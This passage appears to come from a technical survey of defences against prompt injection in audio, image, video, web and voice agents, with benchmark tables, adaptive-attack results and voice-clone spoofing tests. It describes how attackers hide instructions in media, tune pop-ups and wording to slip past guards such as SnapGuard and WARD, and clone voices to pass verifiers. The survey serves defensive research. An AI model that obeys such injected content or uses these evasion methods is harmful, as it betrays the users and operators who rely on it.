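The next table shows the share of users' questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly on attacked media. The first row gives the undefended model's accuracy on clean media for comparison. Hong and colleagues trained or fitted each defence separately for each medium, including the two defences first developed for text.

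| Defence | Audio, 3B | Image, 3B | Video, 3B | Audio, 7B | Image, 7B | Video, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean media | 60.6% | 51.7% | 38.0% | 66.6% | 59.3% | 38.3% |
| None | 25.9% | 42.6% | 20.2% | 32.3% | 46.6% | 27.4% |
| Added noise | 33.7% | 37.1% | 18.0% | 39.9% | 37.9% | 12.0% |
| ARGUS | 33.1% | 49.8% | 36.8% | 35.2% | 54.5% | 36.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 54.0% | 50.2% | 35.3% | 61.9% | 53.1% | 37.9% |
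| SecOPD | 58.5% | 51.7% | 36.6% | 64.2% | 58.4% | 37.5% |
| ERASE | 60.1% | 54.1% | 39.4% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 39.4% |

The last four defences stopped almost all attacks, but they did not restore accuracy equally well. ARGUS let through at most 0.8% of attacks, Meta-SecAlign at most 0.1%, and the other two none. In the audio tests of the 3B model, ARGUS recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the injection, while ERASE recovered nearly all of it.

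A model can stop an attack by refusing to answer or by failing to understand the recording. Added noise had the second effect, stopping every audio attack on the 3B model but cutting accuracy on clean recordings from 60.6% to 34.5%. Hong and colleagues give an example of refusal in which a user asked how much the animal in a picture could weigh, and the injected text told the model to encrypt its answer. ARGUS blocked the encryption and replied "Sorry!", while ERASE gave the right answer, 180 kilograms. Hong and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the point, but the table shows the same gap between ARGUS and ERASE across 1,000 audio questions.

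To measure what the attack success rate misses, Hong and colleagues define injection dependence. Let $Q=\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})$ be the defended model's prediction of the next token from the attacked input, and $S=\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\bar{x},y_{<t})$ the same model's prediction from the blanked input. Then

$$D_{\text{inj}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,S)+\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,Q)\big],$$

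averaged over the tokens of the reply. This is a symmetric KL divergence, since swapping the two inputs doesn't change it. It is zero if blanking the injection makes no difference to what the model predicts.

In audio tests of the 3B model, injection dependence was 6.26 with no defence, 5.15 with ARGUS, 0.432 with Meta-SecAlign and 0.0095 with ERASE. The pattern was similar on a simpler measure, how often blanking the injection changed the model's first choice of next token. This happened 67% of the time with no defence, 72% with ARGUS, 8% with Meta-SecAlign and 2% with ERASE. ARGUS stopped the model from obeying the injection, but the injection still determined much of what the model wrote. Refusals probably account for some of this, because a model's output depends heavily on the injection if it refuses the attacked recording but answers the blanked one.

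A model that ignored every recording would get the best possible score on this measure, zero, and ERASE's training optimizes almost directly for a low score. Task accuracy is therefore the fairer comparison, and ERASE's lead over SecOPD there is small. SecOPD was slightly better on audio with the 7B model. With 1,000 questions per test, a gap of one or two percentage points may be chance, and the audio questions use only 167 different recordings. There is much stronger evidence for per-token feedback from a copy of the model that never receives the injection, which both methods use, than for either method over the other.

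ARGUS also performed far better in Lu and colleagues' tests than in this comparison. The two teams used different models, so the method may work better on some models or need more careful tuning.

### Damage to other abilities

Hong and colleagues tested the defended 3B models on tasks with no injection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in plain text, the original model solved 74.8%, while the versions of ARGUS fitted to audio, images and video solved 3.3%, 13.7% and 0.2%. Most of the loss came from the final check, which wrongly refused 96.0% of replies in the audio version and 82.9% in the image version. These scores only approximate the full defence's performance, but they suggest that a check fitted to one set of questions can fail badly on others. An operator could switch off the check, but doing so raised attack success on pictures from 0.1% to 4.3% in Lu and colleagues'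 tests.

The trained models preserved their general abilities much better. Across six tests of reasoning and perception, the original model averaged 58.5%, the ERASE versions 57.8% to 58.2%, and the Meta-SecAlign versions 59.1% to 60.2%. Meta-SecAlign also reduced errors in transcribing speech, but it lowered the 7B model's accuracy on the benchmark's own clean pictures from 59.3% to 51.0%.

These tests also suggest that ERASE does not teach a model to disregard all text and speech, since the model could still read text and transcribe speech when the user asked it to. After training on pictures, its score on a text-reading test fell from 81.9% to 79.1%. After training on audio, the share of words it got wrong in transcription rose from 7.9% to 8.8%.

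The refund agent has to do more than ignore spoken instructions, because the lamp customer's voice message contains a genuine request. In the benchmark, the user always types the question, and the injected speech never contains anything useful. Hong and colleagues did not test whether a model trained to ignore spoken instructions would still handle a genuine spoken request properly.

### Attacks outside the benchmark

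Asking for random letters is an unusual attack, so Hong and colleagues repeated the test with 75 other instructions, such as answering in Portuguese or adding an advertisement. The undefended models obeyed audio injections far more often than before, with the 3B model fully following 36.8% of them and the 7B model 52.5%. On video, the 3B model's rate fell from 26.9% to 13.2%. With ERASE, the rate was at most 0.2% in every medium, and accuracy stayed close to its earlier level. ARGUS let through 6.7% of audio injections on the 7B model. These results make ERASE's earlier zeros more convincing, at least for audio, although a language model judged most of the outcomes and the test reused the same pictures and recordings.

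Each of these injections still fills one continuous region, either a rectangle or a stretch of time. If a customer writes the instruction across the broken part of the lamp, blanking the instruction would also erase the damage, and the frozen copy could not provide a useful training signal. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and did not test attacks adapted to the defence.

Meta-SecAlign, at least, is much weaker against attackers who adapt. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained only on text, against instructions written in pictures, which an attacker could revise up to 1,600 times per picture. With Meta-SecAlign, 77% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the attacker's goal. With SecPO, which also trains on much stronger attacks, none succeeded, and accuracy on questions about documents fell only from 96.0% to 95.2%. Training on text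 can evidently carry over to words in pictures if the training attacks are strong enough.

The benchmark also has no attacks that alter pixels invisibly. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) edits a model's activations to stop such attacks. It compares the activations an image produces with typical activations from clean images and finds the most unusual directions. It then runs two tests on the model's reply. The first checks whether the reply becomes very unlikely once those directions are removed, as a reply forced by an attack tends to. The second checks whether the reply stays likely when the question changes to something unrelated, such as the capital of France, as a forced reply often does. If either test raises an alarm, the model answers again without the unusual directions.

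AVERT cut the average success rate of such attacks on four models from 86–90% to at most 0.6%, and the models kept at least 96% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. With an older method that steers along one fixed direction, about 81% of the attacks still worked on two Qwen models, although nearly all of them failed on LLaVA. AVERT computes new directions for each image, which may be why it worked across more models. In a small test on one model, the success rate rose to 23–26% when the attacker knew how AVERT worked.

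## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Many defences, including AVERT, do worse once the attacker knows how they work, and the drop is often much larger than AVERT's. A fixed test shows only how a defence handles one list of attacks, and the designers have often worked with that list or a similar one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defence can score well on such a list by picking up superficial features of the familiar wording.

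An attacker who learns from each failure also gains more from repeated attempts than the earlier formula for independent tries suggests. If $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds after all the previous ones have failed, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes six attempts succeeds at least once about 6% of the time. If the chance starts at 1% but the attacker learns enough from each failure to double it for the next attempt, the figure is 51%. A fixed test measures something close to the first attempt's chance of success.

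Ma and colleagues note that many defences for image classifiers failed once attackers adapted to them. They add that researchers in a 2020 study broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

### Twelve text defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models. They tested ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model produce forbidden content. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

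Their automated attacks all repeatedly propose some text, score the defended system's response, keep the best candidates and revise them. In the version they used most on agents, a language model wrote new candidates after seeing earlier ones with their scores, for up to 800 queries per scenario. Other automated attacks used reinforcement learning or the defended model's gradients. The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to write successful injections.

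The table shows results on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. The fixed attack is a single standard template. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted. PIGuard and PromptGuard are small text classifiers. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
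|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

In the GPT-5 Mini column, the fixed template could not show whether any defence helped, because the model resisted it completely with no defence at all. Under the search attack, Spotlighting and PIGuard did help, cutting the attack's success rate on this model considerably. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard held up best, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Training did no better than filtering. Against a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 5% with the template to 96% with search, in line with the model's later failure against instructions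 in pictures.

People were better attackers than the software. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search attack succeeded in 69%, and at least one contestant succeeded in all of them. This overstates the humans' advantage, because up to several hundred contestants tried each scenario while the search ran once. The best contestant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large resources, and for some filters the attackers also saw the filter's confidence score. A customer who sends a photo to the refund agent sees only whether the money arrives. The search needed a median of 13 queries to break undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 to break GPT-5 Mini defended by MELON (counting only the scenarios it broke). A shop might notice 110 odd claims from one account, but an attacker who can run a similar agent at home can practise there first.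 The results are strong evidence that these defences will not stop a determined attacker, but weak evidence about how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed.

### Weaker attackers and harder targets

AutoDojo gives the attacker much less to work with. A language model rewrites an injection a small number of times and is told only how often each version worked, not which defence is running. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate of attacks against PIGuard still rose from 0% to 28.0%. Ma and colleagues criticise the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* as hard to reproduce because people often helped to generate them. The criticism is fair for the contest, but less so for the automated search in the table.

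Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content asked instead of naming an action. An email assistant told to "deal with this message" has this kind of open-ended instruction, as does a refund agent told to sort out whatever the customer wants. This is another reason to write the refund policy as a program in advance.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for a small Qwen model. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

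Some defences withstood adaptive attacks. Five had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini, and AutoDojo failed against one of them, Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defence configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A defence that used ordinary code to check each reply before the user received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Ordinary code suits this task because it can search each reply for a known secret.

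Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because these agents plan before they read the injected text, so the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that defences outside the model are harder to beat than classifiers, because the attacker has to get a consequential action past fixed rules as well as evade detection. It also notes that nobody has put these systems through the systematic, independent adaptive testing that the text defences received. Such tests should probably include attacks like the fake cookie notice that steered a CaMeL-style agent to an attacker's site.

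### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

All of these tests used text. AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, is the most thorough adaptive test so far for web agents that look at the screen. It has 360 attack pages, 180 each for computer-use agents and browser-use agents. Each page shows a pop-up over one of ten real websites while the agent does an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television at Walmart.

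Two of the six pop-ups ask the agent to confirm that it is human, two ask it to sign in, one offers notifications and one offers a browser extension. All of them look like things people click past every day. The button leads to a file download, a sign-in form or a permission page that the attacker controls. The button's target address is in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

In the adaptive version, a language model receives a description of the defence and rewrites the pop-up's title, text and button label. It can also change the page backgrounds, but not the user's task, the button's destination or the attacker's goal. The attacker has up to ten rounds per page, including the original pop-up, and receives feedback after each one, such as the guard's explanation for an alarm. The researchers then test the selected page in three new runs.

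They record three levels of success. Diversion means the agent reaches the attacker's page, and engagement means it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there. Compromise means it requests the file, types something into the sign-in form or grants the permission before the defence intervenes. Recording all three helps to show whether an attack failed because of the defence. With no defence, the browser-use agent reached the attacker's page in every run that included one, but did nothing there in 15.3% of those runs. Someone who counted only compromises could wrongly credit a defence for such failures.

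This table gives compromise rates for some of the defences, all with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent. For WARD, the table uses the larger of its two versions.

| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed | Browser-use agent, adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| Warning in the prompt (VPI-Bench) | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
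| WARD | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Across all the defences tested, adaptive attacks compromised the agent in about 92% of runs for both agent types. That figure mainly reflects the effect of innocent wording rather than adaptation. The fixed pop-ups already beat most defences about as often as they beat an undefended agent, and against those defences the ten rounds of adaptation added only a few percentage points.

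Adapting let the attacker get past SnapGuard, the filter that looks for unusually smooth screenshots and suspicious phrases. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages came from the smoothness measurement, because the pages had plain borders and backgrounds. The adaptive attacker received the measured value and the threshold as feedback, and changing the background was often enough to avoid detection. Du and colleagues, who built SnapGuard, had listed robustness to adaptive attackers as future work.

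WARD's failure is more surprising because its designers tested it adaptively. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, an attacker with up to ten tries per item got past the trained guard on no more than about 6% of items, and a separate set of adaptive text attacks succeeded about 3% of the time on average. But an adaptive test can find only the weaknesses that its rules allow the attacker to look for, and here the attack generator kept only candidates that a validator accepted as valid malicious injections. A polite request to sign in would probably not have qualified, so neither the training nor the test covered it.

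Zhang and colleagues confirmed that WARD works on the kind of attack it was trained on. They ran the same agents on pop-ups from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, which state the malicious task explicitly on the screen. With the browser-use agent, WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each cut the compromise rate from 35.1% to 0%. All three would appear to solve the problem if this were the only test.

### Judging the action instead of the page

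*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes DeAction, which checks each action in two stages before the agent takes it. A quick check approves actions that are obviously part of the task, such as opening the mail program to send an email. All other actions go to a slower analysis, in which a model looks for injected instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke means, predicts its consequences and decides whether it serves the user's request. If the model decides it does not, the agent receives the reasons and can propose another action, up to three times.

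Against fixed attacks, the defence with GPT-5.1 Instant as the guard cut attack success from 60% to 6% for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent and from 32% to 2% for the open model OpenCUA-72B. Success on ordinary tasks barely fell for the Claude agent and rose for the other two. The guard took up about a quarter of the time per step.

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024) found that even a detailed instruction to ignore pop-ups cut attack success by only about a quarter. The in-context defence, introduced by Yang, Ci and Shou in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025), instead gives the agent worked examples to read before it starts. Each example pairs a screenshot with a good response, which lists anything risky or distracting on the screen before planning the next action. Some examples show harmless pages,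 so that the agent does not learn to suspect everything.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the examples reduced the success rate of fixed pop-up attacks from 58.3% to 5.1%. When the examples closely resembled the attacks, 0.3% of attacks succeeded if the agent analysed the risks before planning, and 5.7% if it did so afterwards. In one failure, the agent decided to click a pop-up and then justified the click. The success rate was 6.4% when the examples looked different from the attacks or used a different trick. Yang and colleagues treat that as good generalisation, which it is for fixed attacks, but it also suggests that an adaptive attacker should try pop-ups unlike the examples.

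In AdaptiveVPI, each defence worked best against the harm it was better equipped to recognise. DeAction compares each action with the user's task, and granting a permission is clearly unrelated to a task such as finding a television. With DeAction on the browser-use agent, adaptive attacks succeeded on 43.3% of permission pages, but the overall figures imply about 98% on sign-in pages, where typing a username looks like a normal step. The other defence uses in-context examples that show an agent refusing to enter credentials. With those examples on the computer-use agent, adaptive attacks succeeded on 46.7% of sign-in pages, but the overall figures imply about 84% on permission pages. A developer could add an example for permission requests, but an attacker could then look for something else the examples don't cover.

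### The cost of catching more

Zhang and colleagues also ran the defences on harmless pages from the same ten websites, some plain and some with an ordinary cookie banner. The detectors raised no alarms, but DeAction raised one in 43 of 60 runs with the browser-use agent and in 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. DeAction interrupted 72% of the harmless browser-use runs and still let 70% of the fixed attacks finish, so it hardly distinguished attacks from harmless pages.

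This test used a weaker version of DeAction than the original, so the false alarms are more a warning about small guard models than evidence against the method. The guard was the same small Qwen model as the agent, and Ning and colleagues had found that the slower analysis gets notably worse with a weaker model. The test also ended a run at the first blocked action. In the original experiments, the agent corrected 78% of flagged actions after reading the feedback, so an alarm usually delayed the task by a few seconds instead of ending it.

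Retraining provides the clearest evidence of a trade-off between preventing compromise and avoiding false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained WARD further on their own attack pages, and the compromise rate fell from 91.5% to 0% on the computer-use agent and from 87.0% to 0% on the browser-use agent. They then replaced the pop-ups' text with legitimate notices and removed the malicious links. The original WARD flagged 1.1% of these harmless pop-ups, while the retrained version flagged 38.9% with the computer-use agent and 76.7% with the browser-use agent. On harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench, false alarms rose from 0% to 45.6% and 42.1%, respectively.

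Even the 0% may overstate how well the retrained detector resists adaptive attacks. The starting figures of 91.5% and 87.0% are WARD's rates on the fixed pop-ups, so the retrained detector seems to have been tested on those and not on a new round of adaptation. Retraining had serious drawbacks, and the test seems to show only that it stops attacks the detector had already seen.

If an agent meets 1,000 pop-ups and five are malicious, the retrained detector, with its false alarm rate of 38.9%, would flag about 387 harmless ones along with the five. Some guards, such as *WebAgentGuard*, let a person authorise a blocked action. If this detector's alerts were handled that way, the person would have to review nearly 400 pop-ups to stop five attacks.

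More training can help only up to a point. For any detector that receives nothing but the screenshot,

$$\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{attack}]-\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless}]\le d,$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the screenshots of attacks and those of harmless pages. It is 1 if the two never look alike and 0 if they look the same equally often. Retraining with a harmless twin for every malicious pop-up might bring the false alarms down a good deal, because the texts in this benchmark still differ. But an attacker who copies a website's real sign-in notice pushes $d$ towards zero, and then every extra attack caught costs a harmless page at the same rate.

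### Checking where the link goes

To get past that limit, the defence needs more than the picture. In AdaptiveVPI, most defences had only the screenshot. WARD can read a page's code, but the computer-use agents had no code to pass to it, and the browser-use agent's list of page elements includes a number, a role and a label for each element, but no address. A person with the same information might well click "Sign in" too. These pop-ups are close to forgery because they deceive the agent about what a button does more than they command it to abandon its task.

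The browser has the address, though, and ordinary code can check it before the click takes effect. If a sign-in button on Walmart's page leads to an unknown site, or a button marked "Verify" starts downloading a program, the browser can stop and ask the user. Rewording the pop-up doesn't change the result, because the attacker in this benchmark cannot alter the destination. The check should therefore catch most of these attacks with far fewer false alarms than the retrained detector, but AdaptiveVPI did not test this.

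An attacker who knew about the check would adapt to it too. Many honest websites send users elsewhere to sign in or pay, so a rule against leaving the site would block ordinary tasks, and a list of approved addresses needs upkeep. A reputable site may also host a malicious file. A button can also run a script instead of following a link, and the browser then has to check the script's request. Even so, the attacker would need a suitable address as well as a better sentence, and the address is much harder to get.

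The 92% rate may not hold for stronger agents, because the main agent has only 8 billion parameters. For sign-in pages, any text typed into the form also counted as a compromise, even if it was not a password. Pages that compromised the main agent also compromised two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, in 84% to 95% of runs on average, so the weakness is not limited to Qwen. Neither of the other two is a frontier model, and developers of commercial agents report much lower rates on their own tests. The attacker had only ten rounds, and more rounds would probably raise the rate for the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested.

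## Voice agents tested against hidden commands and cloned voices

A voice agent often has only the sound to judge a request by, whereas a browser can check a button's address before a click takes effect. Suppose the lamp shop lets people phone its refund agent as well as send it recordings. An attacker could hide a command in a recording, play one in the background while a customer talks, or call using a clone of the manager's voice. Checking who is speaking may expose the clone, but it can miss a background command because the customer on the line is genuine.

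### Commands hidden in a recording

Chen and colleagues built AudioHijack, an attack on direct audio models. The attacker alters a recording so that it still sounds natural to a person but steers the model towards a reply or action the attacker has chosen. The attacker controls only the recording and doesn't know what the user will ask about it. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a recorded meeting, and the agent might email the user's calendar to a stranger.

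Across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, the attack's average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on user requests the attacker had not prepared for. These rates are for an attacker who had full access to each model's weights while preparing the recording.

The team then sent recordings that had worked on open models to three commercial agents, two from Mistral and one from Microsoft, using 50 recordings for each kind of misbehaviour. The recordings made the Microsoft agent misuse a tool in 58% of trials and the two Mistral agents in 65% and 41%. The Mistral agent with the 41% rate uses the same audio encoder as the open model but a different language model, and the attack succeeded only 14% of the time when that agent had to produce an exact phishing link. Because the recordings had already worked elsewhere, these rates measure how well a successful attack transfers, not how often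 a new attack succeeds. All three agents are closely related to models with public weights, so a company that shares no part of its model may be harder to attack this way.

### Five ways to look for the alteration

Chen and colleagues found no defences designed for this attack, so they adapted some from text and speech recognition. They first put examples of injected and harmless inputs in the prompt of Voxtral-Mini, a small Mistral model. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the examples lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points, even though the attacker had prepared the recordings without the defence in mind.

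They next asked the model to compare its own reply with the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless inputs. It caught openly malicious replies more often than refusals or replies that ignored the recording, because the latter two look like ordinary failures.

The team tried to detect attacks by resampling the recordings, filtering them and degrading them in two other ways, then measuring how much the model's predictions changed. This worked little better than guessing, with an AUC below 0.6. Masking some of the audio tokens gave a better AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. But with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the detector still missed 21% to 36% of attacks and flagged the same share of clean recordings.

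The most successful method inspects the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier part of the input. An altered recording pulls attention away from the user's request. The detector therefore computes

$$D=W_{\text{recording}}-W_{\text{request}},$$

where each $W$ lists the attention weights from the reply to that part of the input, across all layers of the model. A simple linear classifier then sorts compressed versions of $D$ into attacked and clean. It reached a precision of 98%, which is the share of flagged recordings that really were attacks, and a recall of 93%, which is the share of attacks it flagged.

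When the attacker knew about the detector and pulled less strongly on the model's attention, the detector's precision fell to 90% and its recall to 69%, so roughly 31% of attacks escaped detection instead of 7%. The attack's success rate dropped by at most ten percentage points.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half the recordings in the first test were attacks, the false alarm rate works out to about 1.9%. At that rate, in a service where one recording in 1,000 carries an attack, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught, and more than 100 once the attacker adapted. A developer who uses a model through an API usually can't inspect its attention.

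ERASE and ARGUS blocked most spoken injections in their tests, but those injections used ordinary voices, so the results may not carry over to this attack. Chen and colleagues also left the chained design out of their countermeasure tests. Transcribing first might well help, because the attacker tunes the alteration to how one model processes sound, and a different transcriber may write down only what a person would hear. However, attackers can target the transcriber too.

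### Commands played while the user speaks

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested a cruder attack that needs no access to the model. Someone near the user plays a command while the user is talking to the agent. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of ordinary and malicious instructions and disguised the malicious ones in ten ways. Some of the disguised commands are inaudible, some sound like noise, and some are plain speech that the user may not understand, such as a command in a foreign language.

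The test ran each of 11 models once per recording in a simulated environment. The malicious command succeeded in 49% of runs on average. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 27%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it probably resisted some attacks only because it failed to understand them. The attacks also reduced completion of the user's own request from 76% to 25% across the 11 models.

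Success depended more on how the command was disguised than on which model was attacked. Whispered commands succeeded 6% of the time and foreign-language commands 72%, without any special equipment. The researchers mixed most of these sounds digitally, which makes the attack easier than it would be in a real room. In a physical test at half a metre, average success fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was turned sideways.

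The CADV defence doesn't need a prior recording of the user's voice. It first splits the audio into two tracks, the main voice and everything else. If the second track is loud enough to matter, a voice-recognition model compares the speakers on the two tracks. If they differ, CADV transcribes the second track and checks whether it contains meaningful words. It blocks the request only when all three checks point to an attack.

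CADV lowered the attacks' average success rate across the ten disguises from 49% to about 14%. For foreign-language commands, the rate fell from 72% to 29%. In a comparison on one model, warnings in the prompt helped less, because the model is already processing the mixed sound by then. The tests used attacks that were not adapted to CADV, so these figures are optimistic.

CADV wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests with background noise from a station, a street, a bus or a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases. A tap on the user's own screen would be safer than a spoken confirmation, because someone who can play a command can also play the word "yes".

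CADV also relies on the attacker sounding different from the user. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if the attacker replays the user's voice or clones it well, and leave testing against these attacks to future work.

### How a voice check works

Speaker verification starts with enrolment. The customer records some speech, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers, $e$, that captures the character of the voice. When someone later phones and claims to be that customer, the same network turns the new speech into a list $x$. The system then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

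$$s=\frac{e\cdot x}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}.$$

The system accepts the caller if $s$ is above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine callers. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine callers rejected. At an EER of 5%, the system accepts 5% of impostors and rejects 5% of genuine callers.

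A good clone copies exactly what this comparison measures. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), a study of forensic voice examiners, makes the same point about court evidence, where a synthetic voice can strongly support the conclusion that two recordings come from the same speaker. A voice check therefore also needs a spoofing detector, which scores whether a person or a machine produced the speech. Unless the generator left a watermark, the detector must rely on subtle traces of synthesis, which it learns to recognize from examples of genuine and synthetic speech. A spoofing detector's EER is its error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects.

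In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both components. They set a verifier's threshold so strictly that it accepted other people's voices only 0.01% of the time. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. Depending on the program, 43%, 56% or 83% of the clones passed. The clones' average similarity scores were 0.56 to 0.68, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two genuine recordings of one person. The team trained the verifier themselves on public data, although the paper's abstract describes it as commercial, so the result doesn't measure any particular bank's product.

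Their best spoofing detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on cloned speech from the generators it had trained on, and 24.84% on speech from eight newer ones it had not. The second test used only 326 recordings, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the increase is far too large to be chance.

The chance that a clone gets past both checks is

$$\Pr[\text{passes verifier}]\times\Pr[\text{passes detector}\mid\text{passes verifier}].$$

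If the two results are independent, a clone from the most successful program has about a 0.7% chance of getting through when the detector is dealing with a known generator. At the detector's error rate on new generators, the chance is about 21%, and the shop would also turn away a quarter of its honest callers.

### ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public contests for spoofing detectors. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) reported the first results of the fifth contest in *ASVspoof 5*, and Wang and colleagues (2026) published a longer analysis under the same main title. The data include almost 2,000 speakers reading aloud, recorded on their own equipment. The final test had 16 kinds of attack that did not appear in the training data. The attack builders could tune their fakes against stand-in verifiers and detectors, which made the fakes harder to detect than ordinary clones, but nobody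 tuned them against the contestants' own detectors.

Two established detectors that the organisers supplied for comparison had EERs of 29% and 36%. The best contestant limited to training on the contest's own data reached 8.6%, and the best using models already trained on large amounts of other speech reached 2.6%.

A low EER doesn't mean that a detector is ready to use. The organisers also set a threshold in advance, as a bank would have to, and computed the cost

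$$1.9\times(\text{share of genuine rejected})+(\text{share of fakes accepted}).$$

The weight of 1.9 assumes that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine speaker. This puts the threshold at about −0.64. The detector with the 2.6% EER accepted every recording at that threshold, because its scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold was meant for a different scale. A shop that chose its detector by EER alone could therefore have installed one that let every clone through. Converting the scores with a short formula fixed most of the problem. The third-placed detector, with an EER of 3.4%, already used the right scale and had a weighted error of 0.14 at the same threshold, compared with 1 for a detector that accepts everything.

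Wang and colleagues then tested four of the top five detectors on 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each of several collections. The table gives the lowest and highest EER among the four.

| Recordings | Lowest EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 2015 contest | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| 2019 contest | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| 2021 contest, telephone set | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| 2021 contest, deepfake set | 10.6% | 14.9% |
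| Celebrities and politicians, from social networks and video sites | 6.9% | 14.7% |

New generators alone can't explain results like these, because the 2015 fakes were about ten years old. The genuine recordings also came from different speakers, rooms and microphones. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors overfit to features of particular datasets. Mixing training data from several contests helped somewhat, but no mixture they tried gave acceptable error rates on all 14 collections they tested.

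### Phone lines and live calls

Phone calls remove some of the detail that a detector needs. In ASVspoof 5, fakes were harder to detect after the narrow-band compression typical of phone calls than after wider-band compression. They were harder still to detect after passing through neural codecs, which compress speech with a neural network and then regenerate it. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that detectors which work well on uncompressed fakes do much worse on fakes compressed this way. Wang and colleagues point out that neural codecs also leave traces in genuine speech similar to those of synthetic speech, so a detector may flag a real customer because of the phone service.

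The contest also tested complete voice checks, using only telephone-type compression. The organisers' verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% when it only had to tell people apart, and much higher rates when it faced clones. Among contestants who reported separate scores for the speaker and for spoofing, the best system could keep all three kinds of error to 4.3% at once: genuine callers rejected, other people accepted, and clones accepted. That is a large improvement, but it depends on choosing both thresholds with the correct answers already known.

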